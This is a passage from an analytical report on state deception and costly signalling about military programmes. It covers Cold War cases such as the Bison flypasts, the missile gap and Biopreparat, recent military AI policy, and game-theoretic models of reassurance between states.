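Language models have a different limitation, because they learned from human writing about strategy. In Payne's games, they wrote about escalation ladders and the value of seeming unpredictable, which are familiar ideas from Cold War books. A model that behaves as strategic theory predicts may be repeating the theory, so its behaviour is weak evidence that the theory describes governments.

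Models also differ too much for any one to stand in for a state. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, including one in which rival states choose whether to limit autonomous weapons or accelerate their development. In scenarios of that kind, where each side gains by defecting but both lose if both defect, Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated 98% of the time, GPT-5.2 59% and Gemini 3 Flash 18%. Newer models, which may behave differently, have since succeeded all three models in Payne's simulation, as well as GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, two of the models Ricci tested in June 2026.

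None of these experiments requires the sender to fund a false display from the same budget as the programme it hides. A researcher could test this case by running the worked example with paid players, at levels of suspicion just below and well above the 0.625 threshold. Yoder and Haynes's results suggest that real players would change their behaviour more gradually than the theory predicts, and that some receivers would counter-build even below the threshold.

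## Comparing the model with what states have displayed and funded

Outside the laboratory, historians have to work out a state's type from budgets, archives and the memories of people who took part, often decades later. A case fits the model only if the record shows four things:

- a display, meaning something specific that the state let its rival see, such as a parade, a weapons test, a speech or a planted document;
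- a different programme, which the state was paying for at the time and which differed from the one on show in kind, not just in size or quality;
- intent, meaning that somebody chose the display in order to mislead the rival;
- a response, meaning that the rival spent money, held back or gave way because of the display.

A deception can meet all four conditions and still fail, because the deceiver's gain depends on what the rival would have done otherwise.

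Intent is usually the hardest thing to establish. Mihalka had little direct evidence of what Soviet leaders wanted, so in *Soviet Strategic Deception, 1955-1981* he proposed comparing their public claims with the forces they built. That comparison can reveal a false claim but not necessarily an intent to deceive, because a state may also fall short of its claims if it was too optimistic or production ran late.

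### Ten bombers that looked like twenty

The Soviet Union first showed its new heavy jet bomber, known in the West as the Bison, at the 1954 May Day parade. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, what seem to have been the same ten aircraft flew past the stand more than once at an air display the next year, in different formations, so that there appeared to be at least 20. Because some aircraft in any fleet are always out of service, American analysts could assume a total of up to 40. The ten were probably all the Bisons that existed. Arms Control Wonk (2012) gives a different account, in which ten bombers of two types passed the stand six times at an air show in July 1955.

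American agencies overestimated Soviet heavy bomber production until the end of 1957, and supporters of air power pressed harder for more American bombers. The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bison bombers.

The repeated flypasts cannot explain the whole overestimate, because American officials had begun to revise their figures before the parade. The National Security Archive's *NSC Briefing* (1955), dated 27 April, reports that observers had seen as many as ten of the bombers at once during rehearsals. That count was correct, and it was enough to show that series production had started before the third quarter of 1955, the earliest date in the previous estimate.

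The case has a display and a response, and probably intent, though the CIA history says only that people later attributed the crisis to deception. It fits least well with the second condition, that the state funds a different programme from the one it displays. The bombers were real and Moscow was paying for them, so the flypasts exaggerated the size of a programme it was funding. If Soviet leaders had already decided to fund missiles instead, the bombers would have concealed a different programme, but the CIA history shows only that they had made that decision by the late 1950s.

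The trick required almost nothing beyond fuel, and any benefit was brief. In July 1956, American U-2 spy planes photographed nine Soviet bomber bases and found no Bisons at any of them. The White House used the photographs to refuse Air Force requests for more B-52 bombers. For a year or so, the trick may have made the Soviet Union look more dangerous to attack, but it also gave the United States a reason to arm. In the worked example, a counter-build always hurts the sender, so a state that feigns strength has to hope that its rival will give way instead.

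### Missiles that existed mainly in speeches

On 5 February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". American officials knew that such claims might be false. Their intelligence agencies had produced an estimate on the subject in May 1957, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Deception*. But the agency's analysts still accepted mass production as a fact, according to Parkinson and Potter's *Closing the Missile Gap*, a history published by the CIA.

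The main American estimate, completed in February 1960, forecast how many missiles the Soviet Union would have on launchers. The Air Force dissented from the later figures. Analysts worked out the actual numbers afterwards.

| Middle of the year | Actual launchers | Air Force forecast | Agencies' forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| 1961 | 4 | 185 | 140 to 200 |
| 1962 | 38 | 385 | 250 to 350 |
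| 1963 | 91 | 640 | 350 to 450 |

Khrushchev's speech was only one cause of these errors. Parkinson and Potter put most of the blame on a secret Soviet decision to deploy only a few of the first type of missile. The Soviet Union kept testing that missile, and analysts reasonably took the tests as a sign that it meant to deploy more.

A receiver can discount a boast if it has other evidence that is harder to fake, and the Soviet test flights also let the agencies do this to some extent. A panel of outside experts had expected 20 to 30 flights between November 1958 and July 1959. By August there had been 15, and the panel concluded that the programme was "deliberate" rather than rushed. The agencies adopted this view, and without it their forecasts would probably have been even higher.

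People inside the United States also had reasons to believe the higher figures. The Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles, thought the Soviet Union was seeking decisive superiority. Senators questioned the CIA's director for hours about why his forecasts had fallen. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* describes how John F. Kennedy made the gap a political theme. The game treats the receiver as a single player with one belief, q, but a real receiver includes people who will get money or votes if the rival looks dangerous. Their incentives make it easier for a sender to feign strength and harder to hide a threat.

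Khrushchev gained little that can be traced to the missiles. Horelick and Rush (1965), in *Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy*, describe how Soviet leaders tried to deceive the West and use strategic weapons for political gain, and compare their threats with what they could do. In the first half of 1959, when CIA analysts believed Khrushchev's claim about the missiles, he was demanding a German peace treaty within six months. NATO stayed united and the demand failed. Spies, intercepted communications and photographs settled the question in late 1961, and Kennedy then let Khrushchev know that the United States was ahead.

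Moscow's claim about its intercontinental missiles fails the second condition more clearly than the bomber flypasts do, because Moscow was paying for the same kind of missile whose numbers it exaggerated.

### A fake hit that never took place

From February 1983 to June 1984, the US Army ran the Homing Overlay Experiment, a series of four tests of an interceptor meant to destroy a nuclear warhead in flight by colliding with it. The interceptor missed in the first three tests and hit in the fourth.

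In 1993 former officials told a newspaper that the Pentagon had rigged the successful test to make sure Congress kept paying for missile defence (Los Angeles Times, *Congress, Soviets Fooled on 'Star Wars,' Paper Says*). The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, investigated. GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) confirmed that a deception plan had existed but found that it had not affected any of the results.

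The plan was to make a near miss look like a hit by setting off an explosive on the target if the interceptor came close enough. The interceptor did not come close enough in the first two tests, and according to GAO, the Pentagon dropped the plan before the third. In the fourth test, the interceptor found the target with its own infrared sensor and destroyed it by colliding with it. The Army had made the target easier for the sensor to detect, which GAO considered reasonable because nobody was sure how well the sensor would work. The Pentagon did not tell Congress about the deception plan or the brighter target.

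According to Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* (2020), a study for a Washington defence think tank, the plan began as a way to keep the Soviet Union from learning how far American missile defence had got, and became an attempt to make it spend money on a response. Mahnken gives several reasons why the Pentagon gave up. After two misses, nobody could present the system as reliable. If Moscow discovered the bluff, it might doubt other American technology too. The missile-defence effort was also becoming too large to keep the secret, the deception was hard to coordinate, and managers wanted the staff for other work.

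The last of these reasons resembles the display cost, k, in the worked example, because the deception drew on the same people as the real programme. Its financial cost is unclear, though the wider Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which President Reagan announced in March 1983, had cost about $30 billion by the time of GAO's report.

Soviet leaders did respond to SDI. Mahnken quotes Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, who recalled that they "treated Reagan's statement as a real threat". In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Podvig traces their response through the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's Central Committee on the defence industry. In July 1985 they approved two large research programmes on missile defence and weapons in space, but did not commit to deploying anything. Many of the projects were older ones that the defence industry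 had repackaged to get more money. A commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov had already judged that even prototypes of beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000.

By 1987 the Soviet Union had shifted its emphasis to relatively cheap countermeasures that used proven technology, such as better decoys and missiles whose engines burned out sooner. Some of these programmes reached flight tests, but the main package of missile countermeasures remained a contingency plan. Podvig's documents are better evidence than memoirs of how the Soviet Union spent its money, and they do not support the idea that the United States used SDI to trick it into ruinous spending.

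The test deception therefore meets the conditions of display and documented intent, but not the other two. It would have exaggerated the quality of a programme the United States was funding, and the fake hit never took place, so it cannot have changed Soviet spending.

Mahnken gives a better example of misdirected spending, though nobody seems to have planned it. The Soviet Union developed two very expensive weapons, the MiG-25 interceptor and the SA-5 missile, in response to American projects for fast, high-flying aircraft. The United States never deployed most of those aircraft. The bombers it did use flew in low, and the new Soviet weapons were poorly suited to stopping them.

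### Germ weapons behind civilian institutes

The Soviet biological weapons programme comes closest to the worked example's strike type that displays support. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons but has no inspection system. It then built up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that appeared civilian and did some real medical work. According to a National Defense University paper, Biopreparat's scientists secretly worked on weapons against people under the codename Ferment and against animals and plants under the codename Ekology. Members of the Politburo and the Central Committee and the military's General Staff made the main decisions.

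In the Soviet case, the display, the different programme and the intent to deceive are all well established. When anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed dozens of people, Soviet officials blamed tainted meat.

The cost of the programme is much less certain. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas wrote the standard history of the programme, which the Federation of American Scientists reviewed in *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. They learned far more from interviews with former Soviet scientists and others than from declassified records. Without financial accounts, nobody can say how much of the budget went on the civilian front, which is what k measures.

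The front's effect on American policy is also hard to judge. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before Biopreparat existed, and did not take them up again after the defector Vladimir Pasechnik described the Soviet programme in 1989. If the United States would have held back even without the front, the front did not prevent a counter-build. In the worked example, a strike type whose rival would hold back either way would do better to save the cost of the disguise.

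Proof that the Soviet Union was violating the treaty could have led not only to a counter-build but also to demands for inspections, trouble in other arms talks and more Western spending on vaccines. The front probably delayed these other responses by a decade or more, which was a real gain even if nobody can measure it. That gain is separate from the programme's own results, since the Soviet Union never used the weapons in a war.

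### False secrets for Soviet spies

The United States also deceived the Soviet Union through double agents. A planted document is a display in the model's sense, although only the rival sees it. The journalist David Wise discusses Joe Cassidy, an army sergeant with no training as a spy, in C-SPAN's *Cassidy's Run* (2000). In 1959 the FBI arranged for a Soviet naval attaché to meet Cassidy, and the operation lasted 23 years. It lured ten Soviet spies, and two FBI agents died during it, according to the publisher's account of Wise's book, Penguin Random House's *Cassidy's Run* (2000).

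Cassidy also passed on false information about chemical weapons. According to Lobster's *Cold War Stories*, the aim was to persuade Soviet scientists that the United States had a large programme and to lead them into fruitless research. The United States did have chemical weapons, so only the invented research counts as a different programme. That research was a feint like those in Hendricks and McAfee's model, meant to make a rival waste its resources.

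It may have had the opposite effect. The same account reports an argument that the false secrets spurred Soviet chemists to develop more lethal agents. The publisher says only that the operation "could have" done so. To settle the question, historians would need Soviet laboratory records showing why the chemists chose the work they did. The clearest benefit was that the FBI identified the spies, which it could have done with less dangerous secrets.

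In a similar operation in the late 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union false evidence of a secret US biological weapons programme, partly through Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer working for the Americans. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asks whether US intelligence was "a little too clever". Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the operation "a horrendous mistake", because it may have strengthened the Soviet belief that the United States had never ended its programme.

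If so, the false evidence undermined an honest display. The United States had publicly given up biological weapons and wanted to be believed, but its own agents had been supplying evidence that it had not given them up. In the worked example, a support type that displays strike AI gets at most 8, and only 3.2 if the rival counter-builds. In the model, one decision-maker chooses one display, whereas a real government can send several at once, and the people who plant false secrets may not coordinate with those who negotiate treaties.

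| Case | A different programme? | Intent to mislead | Response to the display | Gain to the deceiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bombers, 1955 | Doubtful; real bombers, inflated number | Probable | Higher American estimates and pressure for more bombers | Doubtful and brief |
| Soviet missiles, 1959 | No; inflated number | Probable | Some effect on estimates | None visible over Berlin |
| US missile-defence tests, 1983–84 | No; inflated quality | Documented | None, because the trick was never used | None |
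| Soviet biological weapons | Yes | Documented | Uncertain; the US had already stopped its own programme | Probably years without exposure |
| US double agents | Partly; invented research | Documented | Possibly more Soviet weapons research | Spies identified, but perhaps worse weapons to face |

No case in the table clearly meets all four conditions. The biological programme falls short only because it is unclear whether the disguise or earlier American policy kept the United States from responding.

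### When states reveal secret weapons

All these states displayed either more than they had or something different. A state with a real secret weapon must instead choose whether to reveal it. Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal?* studies "clandestine capabilities", which work only as long as the rival does not know about them. Revealing such a capability may allow the rival to find a countermeasure, but hiding it means the rival will underestimate the state's strength and be harder to deter. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) had introduced the problem with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which nobody has announced that a doomsday machine exists.

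Green and Long argue that states have more reason to reveal these capabilities during a long peacetime competition, because political influence is useful every year and the war for which a state is saving its secret may never come. Earlier scholars had mostly concluded that states have little reason to reveal them. Green and Long expect a state to reveal a capability more often when it is uncertain whether the rival could counter it and the state could duplicate it, so that a successful counter would not remove the state's whole advantage.

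Mahnken's history of American stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar, illustrates the second condition. In August 1980 the defence secretary, Harold Brown, announced that the United States had developed stealth technology. The Pentagon then kept its first stealth fighter, the F-117, secret until November 1988, five years after it entered service. The CIA knew a lot about Soviet radar research, partly from a spy in a design bureau. In 1985 American agencies judged that Soviet air defences would remain vulnerable to stealth aircraft for at least ten years. By then the United States could reveal a good deal without losing its advantage.

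Domestic politics also affected the timing. Brown made his announcement during an election campaign, partly to answer criticism of his administration for cancelling another bomber. The Reagan administration waited until just after the 1988 election to show the F-117. Because the dates partly reflected elections, they would have been a less reliable guide to American strategy for an analyst in Moscow.

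After the United States deployed the F-117, Soviet spending on air defence rose by 8% a year. The aircraft imposed the kind of cost that the missile-defence deception was meant to impose, but without any false display. Secrecy added perhaps 10–15% to the cost of the B-2 stealth bomber. In the worked example, a false display takes 20% of the budget, but the B-2 figure covers only secrecy, and a state that also had to build something else to show would pay more.

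Responding to Green and Long in *Correspondence*, Allison and Herzog (2020) pointed to another risk, that a technology may spread after a state reveals it. Mahnken doubts that revealing a new weapon during a crisis would override the political pressures behind the conflict. The Republic of Agora (2024) similarly warns that, without better planning in Washington, such revelations would "fall flat" or have unintended consequences.

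Mahnken goes further than Green and Long and suggests that the United States might sometimes hint at weapons that do not exist. It could, for example, show rivals research projects it has already abandoned, so that they waste money on a response, or disclose advances in autonomy to make new weapons seem closer. He does not think the Cold War approach would work unchanged against China, whose economy is much stronger than the Soviet Union's was. A display that cost the United States as much as it cost China would achieve little.

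Green and Long's conditions do not clearly favour either secrecy or display for military AI. A rival that learned how a drone recognises its targets might defeat it with camouflage or decoys within weeks, which is a reason for secrecy. But the drone's owner might replace the software just as quickly, and so lose little by showing the first version. A state would probably be most willing to show that it has such systems and least willing to show how they fail.

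### Military AI in 2025 and 2026

On 9 January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a memorandum telling the armed forces to become "AI-first". Its aims, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026), include more experiments with AI models, fewer bureaucratic obstacles and investment in areas where the United States has an advantage, such as computing power. The public part lists projects for both fighting and office work. Swarm Forge is for developing new ways to fight with AI, and Agent Network is for AI agents that help plan and carry out attacks. The memorandum also has a classified annex.

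This is nearly the opposite of a strike type that displays support. A rival that read only the public text would already know that the United States was paying for AI for attack. The budget is consistent with this. For the 2026 fiscal year, the Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, most of it for aerial drones, though a rival cannot tell from that total how many will attack and how many will watch or carry supplies. The annex may conceal a great deal, but everyone knows it exists, so it is a form of secrecy and would be part of a deception only if the public text pointed readers away from its contents.

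In *The Pentagon's AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, Abou-Elias and Hartung describe AI as "a PR instrument" for obtaining public money as well as a military tool. Some call such display "AI peacocking". The Nation (2026) predicts that haste and the removal of controls will lead to flawed and overpriced weapons. If these critics are right, the United States is exaggerating how well its military AI works, and the intended audience is largely Congress and the public.

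However, rivals hear the same claims. A Chinese analyst cannot easily tell whether a confident statement is meant for Beijing or for an appropriations committee, and may recommend a response either way. One official quoted about the 1984 missile test described the reverse, complaining that a programme meant to deceive Moscow had ended up being used on Congress.

According to Mahnken, China once hid new weapons to delay a joint response by other countries, but later showed off missiles and drones in 2015 and 2019. The parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025 included uncrewed combat aircraft, large uncrewed submarines and four-legged robots. The official defence budget for that year was about 1.78 trillion yuan, or roughly $245 billion, with no separate figure for AI. Procurement notices show interest in both attack and support. Some of the displays may be exaggerated, since a parade cannot prove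 that a drone can choose its own targets, but they do not present China as a country that funds only logistics.

Russia gives outsiders even less to compare, because much of its defence budget is secret. Its leaders have long advertised new weapons, sometimes before anyone could confirm that they worked. In 2018 President Putin used computer animation to present new nuclear delivery systems. The war in Ukraine has produced better evidence about AI. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported that Russia's V2U attack drone carried a computer for recognising targets. Wreckage is hard to fake, and a rival can learn from it what a state has bought, though usually only after the weapon has been used.

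Ukraine, a much smaller power, publicises its attack drones, partly because it needs donors and investors to pay for more. It has also carried out one of the most successful deceptions of the war. On 1 June 2025 it attacked Russian bomber bases with drones hidden in the roofs of wooden cabins, which lorries had carried deep into Russia. The cargo looked harmless, and Russian guards let the lorries pass. But this deception concealed only one operation. Russia already knew that Ukraine was spending heavily on attack drones, and its opinion of the programme did not depend on what the lorries seemed to carry.

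No public case involving these four states passes the test. All four openly display AI for attack and have reasons to exaggerate. The United States and Russia keep parts of their spending secret, and China publishes little detail, but none of this shows that a government is displaying one AI programme to hide another. Diplomatic statements about responsible military AI are not evidence of this either, because a state can support limits on a weapon while funding it, without hiding either.

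### Why a successful deception would be hard to find

A deception that is still working does not appear in the public record, because the rival does not know it has been misled and the deceiver has good reason to keep quiet. The historical cases became known because a spy plane took photographs, a scientist defected, former officials talked to a newspaper, or a state collapsed and left its papers behind. Deceptions that failed or were exposed are therefore overrepresented among known cases, and their poor results do not prove that deception usually fails.

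These accounts can take a decade or more to appear. GAO reported on the missile-defence tests ten years after the last of them. The CIA released Parkinson and Potter's history in 2011, half a century after the missile gap closed. Podvig published his account of the Soviet response to SDI more than thirty years after it began. If a government is disguising an AI programme in 2026, historians may not be able to document it until the 2050s.

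The people involved are also unreliable witnesses. Those who ran a deception have reason to claim that it worked, as some supporters of SDI did when the Soviet Union collapsed, and its targets have reason to say they saw through it. Podvig notes that Soviet officials usually insist they recognised the limits of SDI very early, but admit that it seriously worried their leaders.

By Bayes' rule, the absence of a public case should change an analyst's estimate only slightly. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that at least one major power is disguising a military AI programme, and a 10% chance that such a disguise would have come to light by now. With no public case, the estimate falls from 30% to about 28%. If the chance of exposure were 90%, it would fall to about 4%. These figures are invented, but the argument does not depend on them. The absence of a public case is reassuring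 only if deceptions of this kind come to light quickly, and the Cold War cases mostly suggest that they do not.

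## Making honest displays credible: costly signals

Suspicion also hurts states with nothing to hide. At q = 0.8 in the worked example, it halves an honest support type's average payoff, from 10 to 5. Such a state would like a display that strike types would not copy. The display must be within a support type's means, and a strike type must lose more by copying it than it would gain by passing for a support type.

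### Who has to bear the cost

In the standard version of the example, the cost of a disguise, k, is 2. Truthful displays become an equilibrium only when k reaches 6, because the disguise then costs a strike type as much as the counter-build would. A state might raise k by displaying more of its actual programme. A strike type could copy an afternoon's demonstration of convoy software fairly cheaply, but it would have to buy most of a logistics programme to run an automated supply network across all its bases for a month.

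A smaller increase, to k = 4, leaves a disguised strike type with 6 units of drones. If every sender displays support and q = 0.8, the receiver loses 4.8 on average by holding and 4.92 by counter-building, so it holds. Strike types then get 6, more than the 4 they got when the disguise was cheaper. The receiver still does better than with truthful displays, under which it would lose 5.6, because the disguise takes so much money from the drones.

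A cost that both types bear equally does not separate them by itself. Suppose strike types could get logistics software at no cost (k = 0), but a convincing exercise cost either type m. Each type would get 10 − m if the exercise persuaded the receiver to hold, and 4 if it faced a counter-build. Both would accept a cost of up to 6, so the receiver could not learn the sender's type from the exercise, whatever the value of m.

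An exercise that costs both types the same can separate them if they already differ in some other way. With k back at 2, a strike type would accept a cost of at most 4 for the exercise on top of the cost of its disguise, while a support type would accept up to 6. An exercise that costs 4.5 can therefore separate them. At q = 0.8, honest support types then get 5.5 instead of 5, and the receiver's average loss falls from 5.9 to 5.6. At q = 0.4, support types already get 10 without the exercise, so they have no use for it.

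This result depends on the crude assumption that a counter-build reduces either programme's value by 60%. If air defences reduced a logistics programme's value by only 30%, a support type would give up at most 3 to be believed, while a strike type would give up as much as 4, so no exercise would separate the two types.

According to Yoder, a credible signal has to be costly to a dishonest sender but not necessarily to an honest one. He argues that a state can find such signals more easily when it wants to seem resolute than when it wants to seem friendly. Friendly gestures often leave the sender more vulnerable. A state that ran its whole supply network in front of foreign officers, for instance, would also show them where to attack it. Even states with compatible goals therefore hesitate to make such gestures, so a rival cannot take their hesitation as proof of hostility.

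These calculations assume that a state chooses its display after learning its type. In *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026), the state instead commits beforehand to a rule for when it will send a costly signal, perhaps through a law or an automated algorithm. Because the rule fixes what each type will do, the cost no longer has to discourage imitation, and the state uses the costly signal with the lowest cost. Not sending that signal can even become the sign of greater resolve. As with the promise to bluff only 40% of the time in Paarporn and Brown, the rival has to believe the state will keep to its rule.

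### Four kinds of cost

Quek noticed that Fearon's sunk costs and tied hands differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on the sender's later conduct. The other two combinations of these features are instalment costs and reducible costs. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner looked for examples of all four in AI policy in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

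The table shows the payoffs when each kind of cost is added to a support display in the worked example. Disguise still lowers a strike type's payoff by 2, and m is the size of the added cost. These payoffs apply if the receiver holds and a strike type eventually fields its attack drones where others can see them.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays m | Disguised strike type gets | Honest support type gets |
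|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, only if it fields strike AI | 8 − m | 10 |
| Sunk | At once, whatever it does later | 8 − m | 10 − m |
| Instalment | Over later years, whatever it does | 8 − m | 10 − m |
| Reducible | At once, with a refund if it never fields strike AI | 8 − m | 10 |

In every case, a strike type has no reason to copy the display once m reaches 4. With tied hands and reducible costs, an honest sender ends up bearing no cost, which makes them look better, but a deceiver can also avoid each kind of cost.

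A leader **ties their hands** by making a public promise that they would suffer for breaking, at home or abroad. CSET's examples are national policy statements on AI, votes in multilateral bodies and public commitments to test and evaluate models. A strike type can make the same promise if it expects nobody to notice the breach, if its voters would forgive it, or if the wording excludes its own programme. Fearon found that leaders in his model never bluff with either tied hands or sunk costs, and that they do better on average with tied hands, despite a greater risk of war. His leaders were making threats, though, and a promise not to field a weapon does not commit anyone to fight.

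CSET suggests sunk costs such as licensing and registration requirements for algorithms, or large investments in facilities for testing AI. But a range built to test supply drones can probably test attack drones too. If an exercise costs 4.5 and leaves a strike type with equipment worth 3 to its real programme, the net cost is only 1.5. The strike type then gets 6.5 from the disguise, compared with 4 from being open.

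**Instalment costs.** Quek's example is an American nuclear base in an allied country. Building it is a sunk cost, but the United States must also keep paying to run it. He estimates that one such base costs about $260 million a year to maintain, while the special infrastructure for storing the weapons at existing European airbases cost $384 million in total. CSET's examples for AI are continuing verification of AI systems and tools that track how data centres use their chips. A deceiver can pay until its weapons are ready and then stop. If the cost of 4.5 is spread over five years at 0.9 a year, a strike type that stops after two years pays 1.8 and gets 6.2. Quek recognises this problem and suggests that the sender may need to tie its hands as well, so that it suffers if it stops.

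**Reducible costs.** During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy moved American families out of the Guantanamo naval base. This had an immediate cost but would have made a war less costly, so it made his threat to fight more credible. Reassurance needs the opposite, a cost that the state recovers only by staying peaceful. CSET's examples include investment in interpretable AI models. That seems a poor way to tell the types apart, because an interpretable model is as useful to a drone commander as to a supply officer, so both types would recover the cost. A better example might be a factory that can make only unarmed transport drones, which pays for itself only if the state keeps buying them.

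Many real signals combine several of these costs. Mobilising troops, for example, also exposes a leader to criticism if he backs down. Quek suggests breaking a signal into its parts and asking which kind of cost each part imposes.

### A state that promises restraint

Patell and Guest include each kind of cost in their game between two states. State A is about to gain an overwhelming lead in AI, and its rival, B, must choose between preventive war and waiting. A knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, and it moves first by choosing a signal of size m. If B chooses war, each side loses c and the game ends. If B waits and A then exploits its lead, B loses V_B, which is more than c. An aggressive A gains V_D from exploiting its lead, while a restrained A gains nothing.

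If A holds back, both sides get zero, apart from any cost of the signal. Suppose V_D is 10, c is 4 and V_B is 20.

Sunk costs do not make honest displays credible in this game. An aggressive state would spend up to 14 on a signal that prevented war, because it would gain 10 from its lead and avoid a loss of 4. A restrained state would spend only up to 4, the loss it would avoid. Any cost high enough to deter the aggressive state would also deter the restrained one. In Spence's model of education, the signal costs the honest type less, but in this game the deceiver gains more from it. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

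Tied hands can keep the peace without separating the types, and so can reducible costs. Suppose A will lose at least 10 if it exploits its lead. An aggressive A still promises not to exploit it, since it prefers peace to war, and then keeps the promise because it has nothing to gain by breaking it. B cannot tell which type it faces but is safe from both.

To get separation, Patell and Guest have to add the assumption that an aggressive state loses r if it does not exploit its lead, because it worries that its rival will catch up.

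| Kind of cost | Can make both types hold back? | Can separate the types? |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk | No | No |
| Instalment | No | No |
| Tied hands | Yes, if m is at least V_D | Only if m is at least V_D + c and r is at least c |
| Reducible | Yes, if m is at least V_D | Only if r is larger than the cost of war |

With the figures above, a tied-hands signal separates the types if the penalty is at least 14 and r is at least 4. The aggressive state then refuses to promise and accepts a war. B learns which type it faces, but it would get peace if the penalty bound both types.

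### When power or intentions change

Patell and Guest doubt that any ordinary penalty would be large enough, for a reason they call the power-shift problem. A sum that is enormous today might be trivial to a state that powerful AI had made far richer. American voters might not punish a leader who broke a promise to an adversary and gained by it. Other governments usually hold a state to its word because they will deal with it again, but they would have less influence over a state that no longer needed them. Some penalty would remain, since a state might prefer being admired to ruling by force, but Patell and Guest don't expect it to be enough.

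Intentions can also change after a state has sent its signal, which they call the type-shift problem. If a restrained state turns aggressive with probability p, B expects to lose p × V_B by waiting and c by fighting. B waits only if p is at most c/V_B, which is 20% with the figures above.

Patell and Guest apply this limit to tied-hands signals, but it is a better fit for signals that only reveal intentions. A penalty larger than V_D would also restrain a government that turned aggressive later, unless that government valued domination more than its predecessors had expected.

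The most drastic response is to make aggression impossible, through what Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees. A state could build AI systems that lack dangerous abilities, or that refuse their operators' requests to help attack other countries. It could also adopt "active shields", weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. Locks that prevent anyone from firing nuclear weapons without authorisation are a partial precedent, but they constrain individuals and leave the state free to launch.

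A rival would have to believe that the restrictions worked, that the state had no unrestricted weapons in reserve, and that its AI would not help to build an unrestricted successor. Either side might also try to fool an active shield about whether an attack had taken place. Geographic limits would be easier to enforce, because a drone that must not cross a border only has to track its position. A state with a real logistics programme would give up little by accepting such a limit. But unless the limit was built into the hardware, the owner might remove it as easily as it replaced the drone's other software.

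Other proposals leave a state able to attack but attach a very large penalty to doing so. A state could keep many of its AI chips in a foreign country and use them remotely, knowing that the host would seize or destroy them if the state attacked. This is a reducible cost, but there is no fixed date for the chips' return, so the state cannot just wait to get them back before attacking. Another mechanism would automatically disable important assets, such as military data centres, if sensors detected a first strike by their owner. Patell and Guest call these ideas speculative and think it very unlikely that the United States would accept them today.

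### Why doubt helps

A rival is easier to reassure when it is unsure what it faces. B may doubt that an overwhelming lead is possible, that A is on course to get one, or that A would abuse it. Suppose B thinks each of these is 70% likely, given the ones before it. B then puts the chance of disaster at 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, and prefers war because this exceeds its limit of 20%. A can prevent the war by convincing B that the chance A would abuse its lead is only 40%, which brings the chance of disaster to just under 20%. If B were certain of the first two, A would have to lower B's estimate of the third to 20%.

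Patell and Guest think that several weak measures together might be enough to reassure a rival. They suggest appointing officials known for restraint, giving Congress more say over the use of force, and ending the arrangement that lets the Pentagon report some secret programmes to only a few members of Congress. The reassurance may not have to last for ever if the rival expects to catch up. But a new rule about advanced weapons might instead alarm the rival by implying that the state is close to having them.

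Some of Patell and Guest's results also apply to the worked example, although the state in their model hides what it will want in the future and the sender in the example hides what it is buying now.

- Equal costs remain weak evidence. A deceiver can outbid an honest state whenever it has more to gain from being trusted, as happened above when a counter-build took only 30% of a logistics programme's value.
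- Penalties can be smaller. A disguised strike type gains at most 4 over openness in the worked example, so a certain loss of 4 removes its reason to deceive. Nobody has to outweigh the gains from world domination.
- Changes of type are slower, except where new software can turn support drones into strike drones. There the type-shift problem returns.
- Present spending leaves contracts, factories and test records that an inspector could examine. A future intention leaves no such evidence.

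### What declarations on military AI cost

Governments have made many public promises about military AI, and a promise can tie a state's hands if breaking it is costly. The most recent large set of promises is the declaration from the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. According to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed it. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, counted 40 signatories later that month, compared with more than 60 for the 2024 summit's document and more than 50 for the 2023 summit's. An undated list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45 names. The United States, China, Russia, Israel and India are not among them.

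The states that did sign the declaration (REAIM, 2026) committed themselves to little. It "invites" them to comply with international law, test their systems, train their personnel and conduct legal reviews of new weapons. Its confidence-building measures are voluntary. States may share information about their policies and oversight "where consistent with national security", and may explore visits to one another's facilities on similar terms. The declaration does not provide for inspections or penalties, or require states to disclose their spending.

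A state that broke the declaration would suffer only in reputation, and a critic would struggle to prove the breach. The text does not forbid AI for attack, so Ukraine, which signed it, can publicise its attack drones without contradiction. A strike type and a support type can both sign sincerely, so a rival can learn almost nothing from a signature about which type it faces. In the worked example, the declaration would have to cost a strike type at least 4 to keep it from signing.

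The major powers' refusal to sign is odd if signing demands so little of them. In a game of pure cheap talk, a state that wanted to reassure its rivals would sign at once. Perhaps these governments put little value on the reassurance, or expected signing to hurt them at home or in future negotiations. Dawn also reports that tension between the United States and its European allies made some countries hesitate. A refusal can have so many causes that it is weak evidence of a strike programme. The American and Chinese programmes are better known from other sources.

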